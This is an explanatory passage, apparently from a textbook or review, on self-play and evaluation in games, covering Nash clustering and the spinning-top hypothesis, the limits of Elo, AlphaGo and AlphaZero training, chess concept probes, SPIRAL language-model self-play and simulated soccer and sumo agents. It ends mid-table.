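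A cluster's position in the sequence measures its transitive strength, and the number of strategies in it measures how cyclic the game is at that level. Among the four invented rock-paper-scissors agents, the three leaning ones form the first cluster and the slow one forms the second. An earlier cluster as a whole never does worse than a later one, though individual members may lose to strategies in later clusters.

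The population result partly carries over to clusters. If a population contains a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. This is because it also beats the cluster's equilibrium mixture, which no strategy in the same or a weaker cluster can do.

Cluster size can be a poor guide to the length of cycles. Suppose ten agents are ranked so that each beats all those below it, except that the tenth beats the first. A cycle runs through all ten, so they would share one layer, but Nash clustering puts only the first, second and tenth in the top cluster and gives each of the other seven its own cluster. The long cycles in the signalling proof have this pattern, so a test based on cluster sizes would barely detect them.

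### Tests on nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tic-tac-toe, reversed tic-tac-toe (where making a line loses), Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, so they had to sample them.

For the eight board games, the researchers began with 2,000 players based on search programs. They varied the players' strength by changing the search depth, from zero to nine moves, or the number of simulated games, from 10 to 1,000. Each setting came in 50 versions with different random seeds. Every pair played twice, once with each player moving first. After removing players with identical results, they had about 1,000 per game on average.

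All eight board games had the predicted shape, with the largest clusters at intermediate strength. But even in 3×3 Go, the strongest cluster contained more than one strategy.

For StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues also found the spinning-top shape in the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's league. They warn that the shape describes the league more than the game. They would have expected a wide base because no AlphaStar agent tried to lose, but the base was narrow because later agents had trained to beat the earliest ones, which never had a chance to respond.

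Some games did not fit the spinning-top hypothesis. In Blotto, where two players divide their troops between several battlefields, stronger strategies formed larger clusters. A good Blotto player has to mix many different allocations to stay unpredictable. Two-player Kuhn poker, tested with 64 strategies, seemed to follow the same pattern. Cycles may therefore be most common among the strongest strategies in games that reward bluffing and surprise.

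Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training on each table. They started with the weakest strategies and kept replacing the oldest member of the population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, nearly all runs in the nine games reached the best strategy. The replacement rule is less demanding than the theorem's, which requires a win against every member, and it picks from a finished table instead of training anything new. In its meta-review, NeurIPS (2020) called *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* borderline and wanted a demonstration that its findings were useful, but accepted it for its novel perspective.

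### Could the sampling produce the shape?

The sampling probably explains at least some of the spinning-top shape. Of the 2,000 search players, 900 were programmed to lose, which helps to create the lower half. The upper half may also be partly artificial. In tic-tac-toe, a search nine moves deep reaches the end of the game, so the 50 versions with different random seeds play identically. Removing duplicates would then leave one player at this depth but many at weaker settings. That wouldn't show that strong play in tic-tac-toe has so little variety.

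A random game that Czarnecki and colleagues built as a model raises a broader doubt. Each strategy i gets a strength Sᵢ from a bell curve, and each pairing gets some random noise:

f(i, j) = Sᵢ − Sⱼ + (Wᵢⱼ − Wⱼᵢ)/2

Here f(i, j) is i's payoff against j, and the W terms are the noise. This game also has the spinning-top shape, although it has no rules, styles or moves. Most strategies have middling strength, so noise produces cycles most often at that level. By contrast, Czarnecki and colleagues list games with evenly spread Elo ratings plus noise as lacking the shape. The two kinds of game also differ in how payoff depends on strength, but the comparison suggests that the shape can come just from how many strategies were sampled at each level.

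Cycles may also be lacking because the competitors are alike, as Cebra and Strang (2024) argue in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*. They describe each agent by numerical traits and assume that results change smoothly with those traits. Over a small enough range of traits, the relationship is nearly linear, so results depend almost entirely on rating differences. As the spread of traits κ shrinks, the squared size of the transitive part falls in proportion to κ², while that of the cyclic part falls at least as fast as κ⁴. Halving the spread therefore cuts the ratio of the cyclic part's squared size to the transitive part's to a quarter or less of its former value.

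Cycles can survive, however, if the agents gather around an equilibrium where no small change of traits brings an advantage, because both parts can then shrink at the same rate. In Cebra and Strang's simulations, cycles vanished in the prisoner's dilemma, whose equilibrium is at the edge of the possible strategies, but still made up about 10% of the structure in the game of chicken, whose equilibrium is in the interior.

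A narrow top in a table of snapshots may therefore mean only that training produced similar agents. Cebra and Strang cite Go as a game where the choice of players hid cycles. It looked highly transitive until researchers trained programs that beat superhuman programs but lose to amateurs.

### Human games

Records of human games avoid the problem of artificial players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) and *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which studies Chinese chess, both looked for the spinning-top shape in games played online. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) tested whether results between strong players are mainly transitive or cyclic.

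| Study | Game | Records | One "strategy" | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanjaya and colleagues | Chess | Over 1 billion collected | A band of Elo ratings | Most cycles at ratings of 1300 to 1700 |
| Li and colleagues | Chinese chess | Over 10,000 | A band of Elo ratings | Most cycles at middling ratings |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Chess | 4.7 million | A strong player | Mainly transitive |
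| Bertrand and colleagues | StarCraft II | 1.7 million | A tournament player | Less transitive than chess |

Sanjaya and colleagues used only a sample of their billion records. They drew 120,000 games a month, or 1.44 million a year, from the chess site Lichess and built a separate table for each year from 2013 to 2020, plus one table from another site. In every table, both the largest Nash clusters and the most three-way rings were at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. Simulated training converged with populations of 50 or more, about the size of the largest clusters.

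The rings in these tables consist of rating bands, not playing styles. Players in one band may play very differently, and averaging their results hides any cycles among them. The clusters of around 50 bands also imply that the bands were narrow. Two groups ten rating points apart should score about 51.4% to 48.6%, and without draws it would take nearly 5,000 games to put that result two standard errors from an even score. With fewer games, chance would often reverse such results and create rings.

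Missing data bias the results the other way. When players from two rating bands never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions can't form a cycle. Empty pairings are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so the method tends to find fewer cycles there. Cycles did peak at the ratings with the most players. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck at these ratings because they meet so many counter-strategies, but the method alone could produce the same pattern. Finding the pattern every year doesn't rule this out, because the method didn't change.

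Li and colleagues used the same approach with far fewer games. If they had 50 rating bands, 10,000 games would average about eight per pairing. They also report a ring among three snapshots of an AlphaZero-style program, called "black", "red" and "blue". The printed results have black beating red 62% of the time and red beating black 63% of the time, which cannot both be true. The second figure is presumably blue's win rate against black. Even then, the ring would depend on red's 54% against blue, which is less than one standard error above an even score if they played 100 games, the minimum per pairing.

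Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players and kept only pairs who had met often. In chess between players rated above 2400 and opponents rated above 2200, the largest component of the results was fully transitive when they required more than 80 games per pair. It appeared less transitive at lower thresholds, which is consistent with sparse data creating false cycles, though changing the threshold also changes which players are included. StarCraft II remained less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games. They call a game transitive when its largest component is transitive, so the smaller components of the chess results could still contain cycles.

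### Whether Elo is safe for elite agents

Elo can misrank the top agents even if there are no cycles among them. Bertrand and colleagues show this with three players in a clear order. Suppose the first beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. The average win rates are then 55% for the first, 70% for the second and 25% for the third. When every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks players by these averages, so it puts the second player above the first, even though the first is favored against both opponents.

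Their remedy gives each player a strength u and a consistency v:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The method takes this form when the game is transitive. A consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The first player in the example would have the highest strength but low consistency. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results in Czarnecki and colleagues' payoff tables and predicted them from the rest. On average, their method did better than multidimensional Elo, using two numbers per player instead of three.

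Elo should work best among similar elite agents, since rating differences are then a good approximation, by Cebra and Strang's argument. It is riskier when the leading agents were trained by different methods, or when the game rewards unpredictability, as poker does. The best agents in a table may also be far from the best possible play, where the spinning top is supposed to narrow. In simulated soccer, the apparent cycle was among the three leading teams. When there are only a few elite agents, an evaluator can play every pairing and compare the results with Elo's predictions.

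## Training experiments in board games: from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to language models

The Go and chess agents in the payoff tables come from two DeepMind projects that used self-play differently. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then improved by self-play. AlphaZero, like its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and started with random moves.

### AlphaGo: imitation, self-play and search

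Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe four stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict the next move, using 29.4 million positions from games between strong players on an online server.
2. A copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and learned from the results.
3. The improved network played millions of games against itself, and a value network learned to predict the winner from a position.
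4. In matches, a tree search used the networks to decide which moves to explore and to judge where they led.

In the second stage, each move a in position s changes the network's parameters ρ as follows:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the move, and z is 1 if the player went on to win and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game becomes more likely, even the bad ones, so the network needs many games to learn which moves are good. AlphaGo's network played about 1.28 million games. A new snapshot joined the pool of opponents after every 500 batches of games, which kept the network from adapting too closely to its most recent version.

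The third stage needed 30 million separate games because consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share a result. A value network trained on complete human games memorised their outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Training on one position from each self-play game instead gave errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new games.

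Self-play strengthened the policy network, which then beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations per move.

AlphaGo's tree search worked better with the imitation network than with the self-play network, even though the self-play network won direct matches between the two. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players consider a range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. The value network worked better when it learned from the self-play policy, so self-play helped the finished program mainly by improving how it judged positions.

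AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout. In the payoff table, this full version beat every version with components removed. The version with the policy and value networks but no rollouts still outperformed all other Go programs.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero dropped both human games and rollouts. As Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, it also replaced the two networks with one, whose input is just the stones on the board, including their recent history. The network has two outputs:

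(p, v) = f_θ(s)

For a position s, p gives a probability for every move, v estimates the result, and θ stands for the network's parameters.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. AlphaGo Zero inherited its way of choosing moves within the tree from AlphaGo. Each simulation follows the move with the highest total of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where:

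U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is over all moves b from the same position, and the constant c controls how widely the search explores.

Suppose the search has tried one move 80 times and another 20 times, and c is 1. The first has a Q of 0.10 and a P of 0.6, so its total is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.17. The second has a Q of 0.05 and a P of 0.3, but its total is higher, at 0.05 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.19, because the search has tried it fewer times. The next simulation therefore tries the second move.

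Training repeats four steps:

1. Play a game against itself, running a search before every move.
2. For each position, record the search probabilities π, which reflect how often the search tried each move.
3. When the game ends, label every position with the result z, from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Adjust the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, then play more games with the improved network.

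The fourth step minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when p equals π. The third discourages large parameters, which reduces overfitting. Its constant c is separate from the c in the search. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually a better guide to good moves than p. Training passes some of this improvement to the network, so the next search starts from better predictions.

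AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network against the best one so far after each round of training. The new network took over the production of self-play games only if it won at least 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. This test guards against bad updates, but it doesn't check whether the new network still beats earlier champions.

### Learning with and without human games

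After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the match used the same two-hour time limits as the match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

The score does not isolate the effect of removing human games, because the new program also had a different network and a different search. In a better-controlled test, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network remained better at predicting professional moves. It also played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it after about a day, which showed that a program could reach a high level in Go without human games.

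After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, whose training began with human games, had defeated Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player.

### One algorithm for three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, differs from AlphaGo Zero in three main ways. It predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, since chess and shogi allow draws. It doesn't rotate or reflect positions to get extra training data, because chess and shogi lack Go's symmetry. It also updates a single network continually and uses the latest version for self-play, without first testing whether that version is stronger.

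In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and chose moves in proportion to how often the search had tried them. Random noise at the start of each search made it try moves to which the network assigned a low probability. The chess run took nine hours, during which 5,000 TPUs generated 44 million games.

The AlphaZero algorithm can learn different games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

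AlphaZero, which had no gate, later won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero with the same number of training steps. Strong play in Go therefore does not require a gate, but the two programs differed in too many other ways for the match to measure the gate's effect.

### The matches with Stockfish

Unlike AlphaZero, Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, combined a very fast search, which cut short unpromising lines of play, with an evaluation formula based on features that experts designed by hand. AlphaZero won its first match against Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, as *truth from zero* (2017) reports. It won 25 games with white but only three with black.

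Chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. A fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. It had 64 search threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, and it lacked an opening book, a library of prepared first moves. The version of Stockfish used was also about a year old.

In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a longer rematch against the same champion version:

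| | First match | Rematch |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of hash memory | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, counting draws as half | 64% | 57% |
| Elo lead implied by the score | 100 | 52 |

AlphaZero won again, but its implied lead was only about half as large. The two scores differ by almost three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The original conditions probably helped AlphaZero, although its training setup had also changed between the matches.

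Other matches addressed the remaining objections. AlphaZero beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book. It also won matches that began from the starting positions of the 2016 computer championship, which prevented either side from relying on the openings it usually played.

Hardware is harder to equalise, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero depends on chips of that kind. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, but each of its evaluations takes far more computation than one of Stockfish's. A human grandmaster examines only hundreds of positions per move, according to DeepMind (2018). The test with unequal thinking time is more informative. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, so modest changes in the hardware would probably not have reversed the result.

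### Openings and styles that emerged

AlphaGo Zero's early games resembled a beginner's. After three hours of training, it focused greedily on capturing stones. After 19 hours, its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It also found standard human corner sequences and later abandoned some of them. At 47 hours, the sequence it played most often was one common among professionals, but it eventually played a new variation more often.

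In chess, AlphaZero found all 12 of the most common human openings by itself and played each of them often at some point in training. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared its development with five centuries of recorded human games. They measured the variety of first moves in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options:

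| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 0.33 bits (1.3 moves) | 1.87 bits (3.7 moves) |
| AlphaZero's network | 4.32 bits (20 moves) | 2.86 bits (7.3 moves) |

Human players at first strongly preferred to open with the king's pawn and gradually accepted alternatives, while AlphaZero started with all 20 legal opening moves and narrowed them down. The AlphaZero figures are the network's move probabilities before any search, and the human records leave out most beginners, whose games might have been more varied.

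Separate training runs settled on different openings. Grandmasters consider two of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. Snapshots from a single run can therefore miss styles of play that another run would have produced.

AlphaZero also developed a playing style that chess players recognised as distinctive. It gave up pieces for long-term advantages, and it tended to advance the pawns at the edges of the board, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) mention in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

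### When chess concepts appear in the network

McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human concepts inside AlphaZero. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a concept, such as whether the king is in check, from the activity in one layer of the network. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and stage of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on new positions. As controls, they also probed the raw input and an untrained network.

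Many human concepts became much easier to predict from AlphaZero's internal activity after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Prediction accuracy usually rose through the first half of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. But as AlphaZero grew stronger, its internal activity matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first and then less closely.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts. The number and type of pieces mattered first. King safety and mobility, the freedom of the pieces to move, gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The weights for the individual pieces eventually approached the values human players use. This evidence is still correlational, but it links the concepts to the network's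 predictions.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between snapshots before he saw the other results:

| Match | Wins, draws and losses for the later snapshot | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 steps against 16,000 | 100, 0, 0 | Knowing what pieces are worth |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 79, 20, 1 | Judging king safety and attacks |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 52 wins, 8 losses | Knowing which attacks will succeed |

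His account broadly agrees with the probes. It also shows that each rating gain came mostly from a different skill, which a single number can't show.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers already know how to define. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that human players might lack. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separated them:

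minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the better and worse lines. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v, and keeping it small favours directions that involve few neurons.

This produced many candidate concepts, which had to pass two tests. The first kept a concept only if an early AlphaZero snapshot improved on new examples of it after training on example positions. The second kept a concept only if activity from AlphaZero's games described it better than activity from human games did. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

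Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from choosing AlphaZero's move, which counted as the correct answer, 25% of the time to 47%. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

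Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that breakdown implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant.

It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. As a control, they also trained the snapshot on random AlphaZero positions, which helped it much less, but the human study had no control group.

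### Why a rising self-play rating can overstate progress

AlphaGo Zero's gate would not prevent rock-paper-scissors cycling. If three playing styles form a cycle in which each beats the previous one 55% of the time, every new version passes the gate, and a rating that adds up the successive gains rises by 105 points each time the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero's published ratings were more robust than that because they came from a tournament between many training iterations. A rating fitted to all three pairings in the ring would show no gain. But each tournament included only one outside player, such as Stockfish, so most of the evidence still came from games between versions of AlphaZero.

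Snapshots of the same program tend to share weaknesses. Suppose they all misplay a certain kind of position, and a new snapshot learns to steer games towards it. If the new snapshot wins 70% of its games against the others, its rating will be 147 points higher than theirs, but it will do no better against an outside opponent that handles those positions well. A weakness that no snapshot learns to exploit never affects the ratings, which is how serious flaws in Go programs could remain hidden.

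Very large ratings also depend on extrapolation. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Under the Elo formula, that gap implies that AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 4,100. The three-day version's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee supports a lead of only about 600 points by itself, since a player with a 97% chance of winning each game would sweep 100 games about one time in 20. Estimates of larger gaps depend on results against players of intermediate strength, and on Elo's assumption that such results carry over to direct matches.

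Rating gaps also mean different things in different games. *truth from zero* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players, and AlphaZero less than 700 points above the best human chess players. Strong chess players often draw, which narrows rating gaps, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that AlphaZero learned less about chess.

AlphaZero's progress was still real. Its matches against Stockfish are much better evidence of general strength than another hundred rating points gained against old snapshots of itself, because Stockfish took no part in AlphaZero's training and had a completely different design.

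### Self-play for language models

In board games, the aim of self-play is to win. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to make language models better at tasks other than the games they trained on. Earlier self-play experiments with language models had used a single word game or one-step coding problems. *SPIRAL* trained models on three multi-turn text games: tic-tac-toe, two-player Kuhn poker and a simple trading negotiation.

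One model plays both sides, and its instructions specify its role. It writes out its reasoning and then its move, and the only reward is 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. Training makes all the text that led to a win more likely, much as AlphaGo's second stage did for moves that led to a win.

Unequal roles complicate this. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so some wins reflect the role more than the reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore keep a running average b of the results for each role p in each game G, and reward the model only for doing better than that average:

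A = R − b(G, p)

R is the result and A is the training signal. If the first player averages 0.3, a win gives A = 0.7 and a loss gives A = −1.3. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their performance on other tasks fell.

After 400 training steps, the models took eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table compares their average scores with those of models that learned to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model:

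| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the best average every time, though imitation did better on some individual tests with Llama. The gains were large for the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and at most two points for the other two. Ordinary later training may therefore provide some of the same improvement. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together.

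Another control replaced self-play with fixed opponents. Performance collapsed when the model trained against random moves. Training against either of two existing language models helped at first, but the gains levelled off. Against one of these, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, yet performance on other tasks improved less than with self-play. These results suggest that an improving opponent matters. They do not show that games are better training than mathematics problems, because the main comparisons included no model trained on such problems with the same amount of computation.

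Liu, Yu and colleagues also looked for reasoning habits that carried over from games to mathematics. Using GPT-4.1 as a judge, they found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. The similar figures for case analysis are consistent with transfer, but they do not prove that the games caused the case analysis in mathematics.

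During self-play, the model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 52%, even as its test scores on other tasks rose. A board-game rating can also rise without general progress.

Results against a fixed opponent and results between the models differed even more sharply in games the models had not trained on. In a dice game called Pig, the model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, about the same as the models trained only on poker or tic-tac-toe. When the three played one another, the negotiation model won 1.1% of its games and the poker model won 91.7%, a difference that the earlier games had not shown because Gemini was too weak an opponent.

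## Training experiments in simulated soccer and other physical games

An untrained Go program can play legal moves, but an untrained player in a physical game mostly flails or falls over and almost never scores, so it learns very little from wins and losses. Researchers therefore add other help, such as small rewards for moving towards the ball. This help makes it harder to tell which skills came from competition.

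Liu and colleagues kept movement simple in their 2019 soccer environment. Each player is a sphere that chooses three numbers at each step to control its acceleration, turning and jumping. It receives 93 numbers describing its own motion, the ball, the pitch and the other players. Players start each match at random positions, and during training the pitch varied from 20 by 15 metres to 28 by 21 metres, so agents could not rely on fixed distances.

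### Population-based training

Population-based training runs many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. Liu and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on the video game capture the flag:

1. Create 32 agents with equal ratings and randomly chosen settings, such as how fast they learn.
2. For each match, draw four agents at random and form two teams of two.
3. Let each agent learn from its own experience, treating the other three players as part of the environment.
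4. Update the agents' Elo ratings after the match, using the average of the two members' ratings for each team.
5. Once an agent has learned from 2 billion frames of play, compare it with another agent drawn at random. If the ratings give it less than a 47% chance of winning, overwrite its network with the other agent's.
6. For each setting, toss a coin to decide whether the weaker agent also adopts the stronger one's value. Then give each setting a 10% chance of a random change of about 20%.
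7. Continue training, and wait at least 400 million frames before considering the same agent again.

A 47% chance of winning corresponds to a deficit of about 21 Elo points. The rating step size is only 0.1, compared with 16 or 32 in chess, so beating an equal opponent adds just 0.05 points. A gap of 21 points therefore takes hundreds of matches to build up, so a few lucky wins cannot trigger the copying.

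The copying relies on Elo ratings, which depend on who else is in the population. If playing styles beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, an agent's rating can fall because the style it beats has become rare, and the method may then overwrite an agent that would have been useful later.

The settings include the weights of the rewards. Each agent maximises:

J = E[Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ(t)]

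Here rⱼ(t) is reward j at step t, αⱼ is its weight, and γⱼ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The four rewards are one for scoring, a penalty for conceding, and two helper rewards for moving towards the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the value of a reward about 3.5 seconds away, while 0.999 halves it at about 35 seconds. Separate discounts let an agent chase the ball for immediate reward but plan much further ahead for goals.

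Match results determined which reward weights were kept. The weight on running towards the ball soon fell. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero at first and grew again late in training, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. The discount factors for goals rose, while the one for running towards the ball came to favour immediate rewards.

### Which components helped

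Liu and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the expected goal difference against their three test teams:

| Added component | Effect |
|---|---|
| Copying and mutation | Rapid improvement once copying began, at 2 billion steps |
| Helper rewards | Much earlier wins against a team that moves at random |
| Memory in the critic | Level with the test teams after 22 billion steps instead of 35 billion |
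| Memory in the policy as well | Worse results against the test teams |
| A separate estimate and discount for each reward | A goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but a lower final level |

The critic is a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. That reward depends on who else is playing. Agents are not given the other players' identities, but a critic with memory can infer them from the players' behaviour. Memory in the policy may have hurt performance because agents adapted too closely to members of their own population. Liu and colleagues repeated only one of the experiments with different random seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

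### From ball chasing to passing

Early in training, both teammates rushed at the ball. Their average speed towards it then fell, and they spent more time at least five metres apart. These changes rule out constant ball chasing, but they are weak evidence of cooperation, because two players who ignored each other would also spread out if one were slow or kept missing the ball.

Passes are more informative. Liu and colleagues counted a pass when two teammates kicked the ball in succession, and an interception when the next kick came from an opponent. The overall rates of both stayed flat. Over distances of more than ten metres, however, passes rose sharply until they were as common as interceptions, which did not increase.

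If long kicks reached each of the other three players equally often, there would be two interceptions for every pass. Equal numbers of passes and interceptions are therefore better than chance, but they don't show whether the kicker aimed at its teammate. The helper reward for moving the ball towards the goal is also given for any hard kick upfield, wherever the teammate is. However, that reward alone would not explain why long interceptions did not rise along with long passes.

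To test whether players take their teammates into account, Liu and colleagues changed one object's position in a player's input and measured how much its choice of action changed:

Divergence = average of D_KL(π(· | s′) ‖ π(· | s))

In this formula, s is the original situation, s′ is the same situation with one object moved, and π gives the probabilities of the player's actions. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Moving the ball always had the largest effect. The effect of moving other players began to grow at about 5 billion steps, and moving a teammate had more effect than moving either opponent.

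This shows that the teammate's position influences the player, which the pass count cannot reveal, but not that the influence is cooperative. A player that used its teammate's position only to reach the ball first would also score highly. Liu and colleagues could apply the test only to agents without memory, and some of the altered situations may never occur in a match.

The most direct evidence of passing comes from a staged situation in which one player has the ball, two opponents stand in front of that player, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. Liu and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each side and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds. After 5 billion training steps, there were no passes and 100 interceptions with the teammate on one side, and 31 passes and 90 interceptions with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, there were 76 passes and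 24 interceptions for one side, and 56 passes and 27 interceptions for the other.

The younger agent always tried to dribble past the opponents, wherever its teammate was, so its 31 passes were probably accidents and give a rough baseline. The rise from 31 to 132 passes over both sides is convincing evidence that the older agent had learned to use its teammate. But this was one agent in a situation designed to reward passing, so we can infer little about how often it passes for the same reason in a normal match.

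### Sumo and other one-on-one contests

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had already trained more complicated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, to compete without teammates. The four contests were a race to opposite goals, a game in which one player blocks the other's path, sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out.

Helper rewards for standing and moving faded out early in training. With s_t as the helper reward at step t and R as the result of the contest, the total reward was:

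r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) · 1[t = T] · R

The last term counts only at the final step T. The factor α_t falls steadily to zero, usually within the first 10% to 15% of training, and after that the reward depends only on the contest.

The humanoids learned several moves that earned no helper reward. They took up a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers feinted left and right before shooting.

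Bansal and colleagues tested the role of competition by leaving the helper rewards on throughout training. The sumo agents only stood up and moved to the centre, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Both lost clearly to agents whose helper rewards had been phased out. The agents needed helper rewards to get started, but those rewards alone did not lead to good play.

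The choice of past opponents mattered too. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents with four different rules and had them compete against one another:

| Opponents during training | Humanoid win rate | Ant win rate |
|---|---|---|
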